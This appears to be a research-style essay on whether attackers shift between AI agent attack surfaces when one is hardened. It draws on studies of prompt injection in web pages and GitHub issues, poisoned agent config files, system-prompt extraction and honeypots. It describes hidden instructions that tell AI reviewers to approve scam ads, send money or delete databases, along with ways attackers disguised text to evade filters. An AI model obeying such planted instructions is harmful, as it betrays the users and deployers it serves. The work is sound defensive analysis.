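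*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious attempts. A scam page for "military glasses" contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or delete a database. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing such instructions, but knew of no confirmed case in which the instructions to approve an ad had fooled a working ad-review system.

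The scam page shows one way attackers respond to a defense. If an advertising company puts an AI reviewer between scammers and the public, the reviewer becomes a new surface to attack. The company may still be better off, but only if the reviewer stops more scams than it lets through because of hidden instructions.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint's researchers found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools. Such tools could let attackers switch surfaces suddenly, because one change by the toolmaker would redirect everyone using the tool.

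### Attackers who study their target

The attacks on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, look quite different. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text that these agents read. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that an agent receives but people can't see on the page.

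They found only 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, but 24 of these addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields. The attackers must have read the project's published workflow files first. In one case, the attacker had seen the defense and wrote a false note to get past it. The note told an agent that screened bug reports to emit the exact values that its security gate checked for.

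All nine of these attacks targeted projects owned by Google or Microsoft. Major AI or cloud companies were the targets of 19 attacks, so nearly half of those attackers had studied the agent's internals. None of the other 24 attacks, mostly on small or obscure projects, referred to any internals. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a well-known developer faces a different mix of attackers from an ordinary one and should not base its plans on the average mix.

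At least one attacker revised what looks like a failed attempt. The same request appeared twice in one project, the second time with its characters disguised to slip past filters. In another project, two attempts to steal secrets came nine days before an attempt to forge the agent's verdict. All three went through bug reports, and Nakibly and Babo don't say whether the same person was behind both the attempted thefts and the attempted forgery. These cases suggest that attackers change their wording or aim, but not that they switch surfaces.

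Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. A simple filter outside the model seems to work very well against current attacks on this surface. An attacker who learned of the filter could put the instruction in visible text instead, as the Cline attacker did with a bug report's title.

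### More attacks or more detections

The most widely repeated sign that attackers are moving toward injection comes from the security company Check Point. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) found that detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything the company observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed about the same.

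The description of this figure changed as it spread. Check Point Research's July summary put it under the heading of indirect prompt injection but still specified longer payloads. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) then reported it as a fivefold rise in detections of injection generally. Check Point didn't count injections directly. It reasoned that injections tend to arrive in long documents, so a rise in long malicious prompts is consistent with more injection.

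Detections can also rise without any change in what attackers do. Check Point Research notes that prompts were growing longer as companies adopted agents that read web pages and documents. Suppose 1% of long documents contain an attack, and the share of prompts that include a long document rises from 10% to 50%. The share of prompts with a detection then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though each document is no more likely to contain an attack. A new detector, new customers or more false alarms could have the same effect.

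The increase still matters to a company that runs agents, because its agents would meet five times as many attacks per prompt. But it doesn't show displacement, which would require attacks to become less common somewhere else. The stable rate for short prompts is weak evidence against displacement, since that rate should have fallen if attackers had given up on typing attacks directly into a chat.

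The GitHub study shows how much the number of detections can differ from the number of attacks. The table shows how often hidden text aimed at AI agents was found in new bug reports and proposed changes. In June, one account posted the same hidden text in eleven of its own projects, so those are counted as one attack in the last column.

| Month in 2026 | Hidden texts aimed at AI, per million items | Attacks | Attacks, with the bait counted once |
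|---|---|---|---|
| June | 7.0 | 15 | 5 |
| July | 9.2 | 5 | 5 |
| August | 14.7 | 8 | 8 |
| September | 15.4 | 4 | 4 |

Hidden text aimed at AI more than doubled relative to the number of items, while attacks showed no clear trend. Most of the growth came from projects leaving hidden notes for their own agents. A company that counted every hidden instruction as an injection would have wrongly reported a surge in attacks.

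Automated classification can mislead in the same way. Nakibly and Babo's second-stage classifier had more context than the first, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 attack labels left after standard project templates were removed. The classifier had also put 11 real attacks in another category. A defender who used the unchecked labels to divide a budget would have relied mostly on false alarms.

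Google's figure is better suited to measuring a trend, because the company repeated its search on successive versions of the same archive. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. However, Google gave no counts, and it found few attacks of some kinds. An increase from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%, and could easily be due to chance.

### Poisoned tools, files and memory

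Attackers already use several forms of poisoning, but nobody has counted them in a way that allows comparison with injection. Check Point describes GlassWorm, self-spreading malware that hides in programmers' add-ons and has copied itself into packages of agent tools across more than 150 code repositories. Another worm planted itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools as it moved between machines. Months earlier, Check Point researchers had found that a project's settings file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project.

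That sequence looks like attackers adopting a published idea, but it doesn't prove that they learned it from Check Point. The developer had fixed the original flaw by then. The worm exploited the broader tendency of several coding agents to load and trust the files in a project, which a fix to one product doesn't remove.

States have tried to influence models through the public web. According to Check Point, a pro-Russian network published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024, and an audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated its claims about a third of the time. The audit alone doesn't show whether the chatbots got the claims from training data or from web searches. An operation of this size needs money and patience, so the people running it probably wouldn't switch to hijacking a support assistant if developers screened training data better.

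There is less evidence on planted memories. Microsoft's count of companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons shows that marketers try to plant them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, one through poisoned memory, but these were demonstrations. The lack of recorded attacks could mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them.

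The closest thing to displacement in this field is a change in how criminals misuse AI agents for hacking. Check Point reports that single-prompt jailbreaks have become fragile because AI companies keep fixing the weaknesses and banning accounts. Some criminals now put their instructions in a configuration file that a coding agent loads and trusts at the start of every session. One hacker used this method while breaching Mexican government agencies, and criminal forums now sell ready-made files.

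However, Check Point gives no counts of either method over time, so it isn't clear how many people switched and how many added a new method. Hackers may also have been drawn to the files regardless of any hardening, because they only need to write a file once.

Check Point read the internal messages of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims, and found its members discussing which commercial AI tool had the weakest safeguards. They preferred several less restricted Chinese models. For this kind of misuse, an attacker's choice of surfaces includes other companies' products, so if one developer strengthens its safeguards, the attacker may switch to a competitor.

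### What an outsider can learn

Attackers can learn a lot about an agent before they send any malicious requests. The files that define a project's agents, including the names of their tools, are often public on GitHub. When the instructions are private, attackers try to extract them. In the attacks on AI systems that Check Point reviewed from late 2025, the most common goal was to reveal the system prompt. This prompt contains the developer's instructions to the model and can list its tools and what it must refuse.

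Attackers can learn something about an agent's defenses from published system cards, but usually less than they would learn by testing the agent. From Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, an attacker could learn that the coding breaches in the first test came through the older model standing in for it, which might take a long time to work out by probing from outside. A success rate alone is less useful because the attacker can estimate it by trying. Attackers also can't learn from the card what permissions a particular deployer has granted.

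How many tries are enough depends on how weak the surface is. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs about

$$k=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. The costs below assume five cents per attempt, which is only for illustration.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.45 |
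| 1% | 299 | $15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $150 |

Making a surface a hundred times harder to breach adds less than $150 to this attacker's costs. That would deter someone who wants to promote a blog, but not someone trying to steal the credentials for a popular program. Hardening achieves more when each attempt requires a new verified account or risks exposure. Real attempts aren't independent, so the number needed can be far higher than this estimate assumes.

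An attacker can find the weakest surface without trying to identify it. Suppose attempts succeed 5% of the time on one surface and 1% on each of two others, and an attacker picks a surface at random each time. The first success will come through the weakest surface 71% of the time. If attackers then repeat whatever worked, most later attacks will go to that surface, as they would if the attackers had seen the defender's plan. Hiding a weakness offers little protection here unless the developer also limits how often people can try.

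If an agent uses an open model, which anyone can download, an attacker can run a copy and test as many attacks as they like without the deployer seeing them. Nakibly and Babo's offline replay was a test of this kind. The copy won't include the deployer's filters or permissions, so an attack that works on it may still fail on the real agent. Few ordinary criminals may be testing attacks this way for now. Check Point found that those who tried running their own models for hacking complained about poor performance and expensive hardware, and The Gentlemen admitted they didn't know how to run their own.

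Probing is already common. The security company GreyNoise counted about 91,000 attack sessions against AI systems in one quarter, according to Check Point. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that imitated unprotected servers running language models and recorded what attackers did. Attackers scanned and used nearly all the exposed endpoints, adapted their methods to language models, and often combined several methods in one campaign. An open server attracts people who scan the whole internet, so these results don't show that attackers would treat a well-guarded agent the same way.

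AI may also make decoys less useful. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an automated hacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues for spotting them, compared with 19% without the clues. Anyone can add such clues to a prompt, so a widely used decoy may stop working once someone publishes a way to recognize it. A developer that uses decoys to learn which surfaces attackers prefer would then mainly observe the least careful attackers.

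### Opportunists and targeted adversaries

Opportunists reuse known attacks and exploit whichever agents fall for them. People who put copied templates on web pages mostly behave this way, whatever their motives. Their past attacks are a reasonable guide to their future ones, so a defender can block the common templates, fix the weaknesses they exploit, and divide the rest of the budget according to where attacks arrive. Against mass scanners who try every method at once, the defender should minimize the total loss across surfaces.

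Targeted adversaries choose a victim, study its defenses and keep trying. The clearest examples are the attackers who referred to Google's and Microsoft's internal tools by name. Leveling works best against these adversaries, as long as they can reach more than one surface and extra defensive effort makes each surface harder to breach. It also helps to limit what the agent can do and to keep secret the details they can't easily test, such as an auditor's next random check.

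Most defenders face both types. In the running example, leveling had a lower expected loss than following past attacks once about 23% of attacks came from people who switch. The nine GitHub attacks that named an agent's internals make up 21% of the 43, or 27% if the eleven bait issues count as one. This is a very rough stand-in for the share of attacks from people who switch, because studying a target isn't the same as switching surfaces. With so few attacks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The best available estimate could therefore be above or below the 23% threshold.

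Even if few attackers switch surfaces, leveling can be the better plan when their breaches do enough harm. In the running example, it would be better if switchers made only 5% of attacks but each of their breaches did at least six times as much harm as an opportunist's. That condition probably holds for an agent that can move money or publish software, but probably not for one that summarizes public web pages for a single user and has no access to private data.

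No published study appears to have tracked attackers before and after a developer hardened one surface of an AI agent. The web and GitHub studies record what attackers wrote but not which defenses they faced. Laboratory tests keep attackers on one surface. Companies that can see both the attacks and when they made their own fixes have not published the two together.

GitHub would be a good place to test whether attackers switch surfaces. Nakibly and Babo mention a platform that removes hidden comments before its agent reads anything. A researcher could compare projects that adopt such a filter with similar projects that don't, and count attacks in hidden comments, titles, visible text and code. If attackers switched, attacks in hidden comments would fall and attacks elsewhere would rise. Researchers could also follow the same people over time, because half of the accounts that still exist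 were at least 2.8 years old when they posted the attack.

Displacement is hard to measure mainly because recorded attacks are rare. At five a month, a fall from 20 attacks to 10 between one four-month period and the next could be chance, because two periods with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. A large AI company sees far more attempts and could measure displacement much sooner. It could release a filter to a random half of its customers, then compare how many attacks reached each group through the surfaces the filter doesn't cover.
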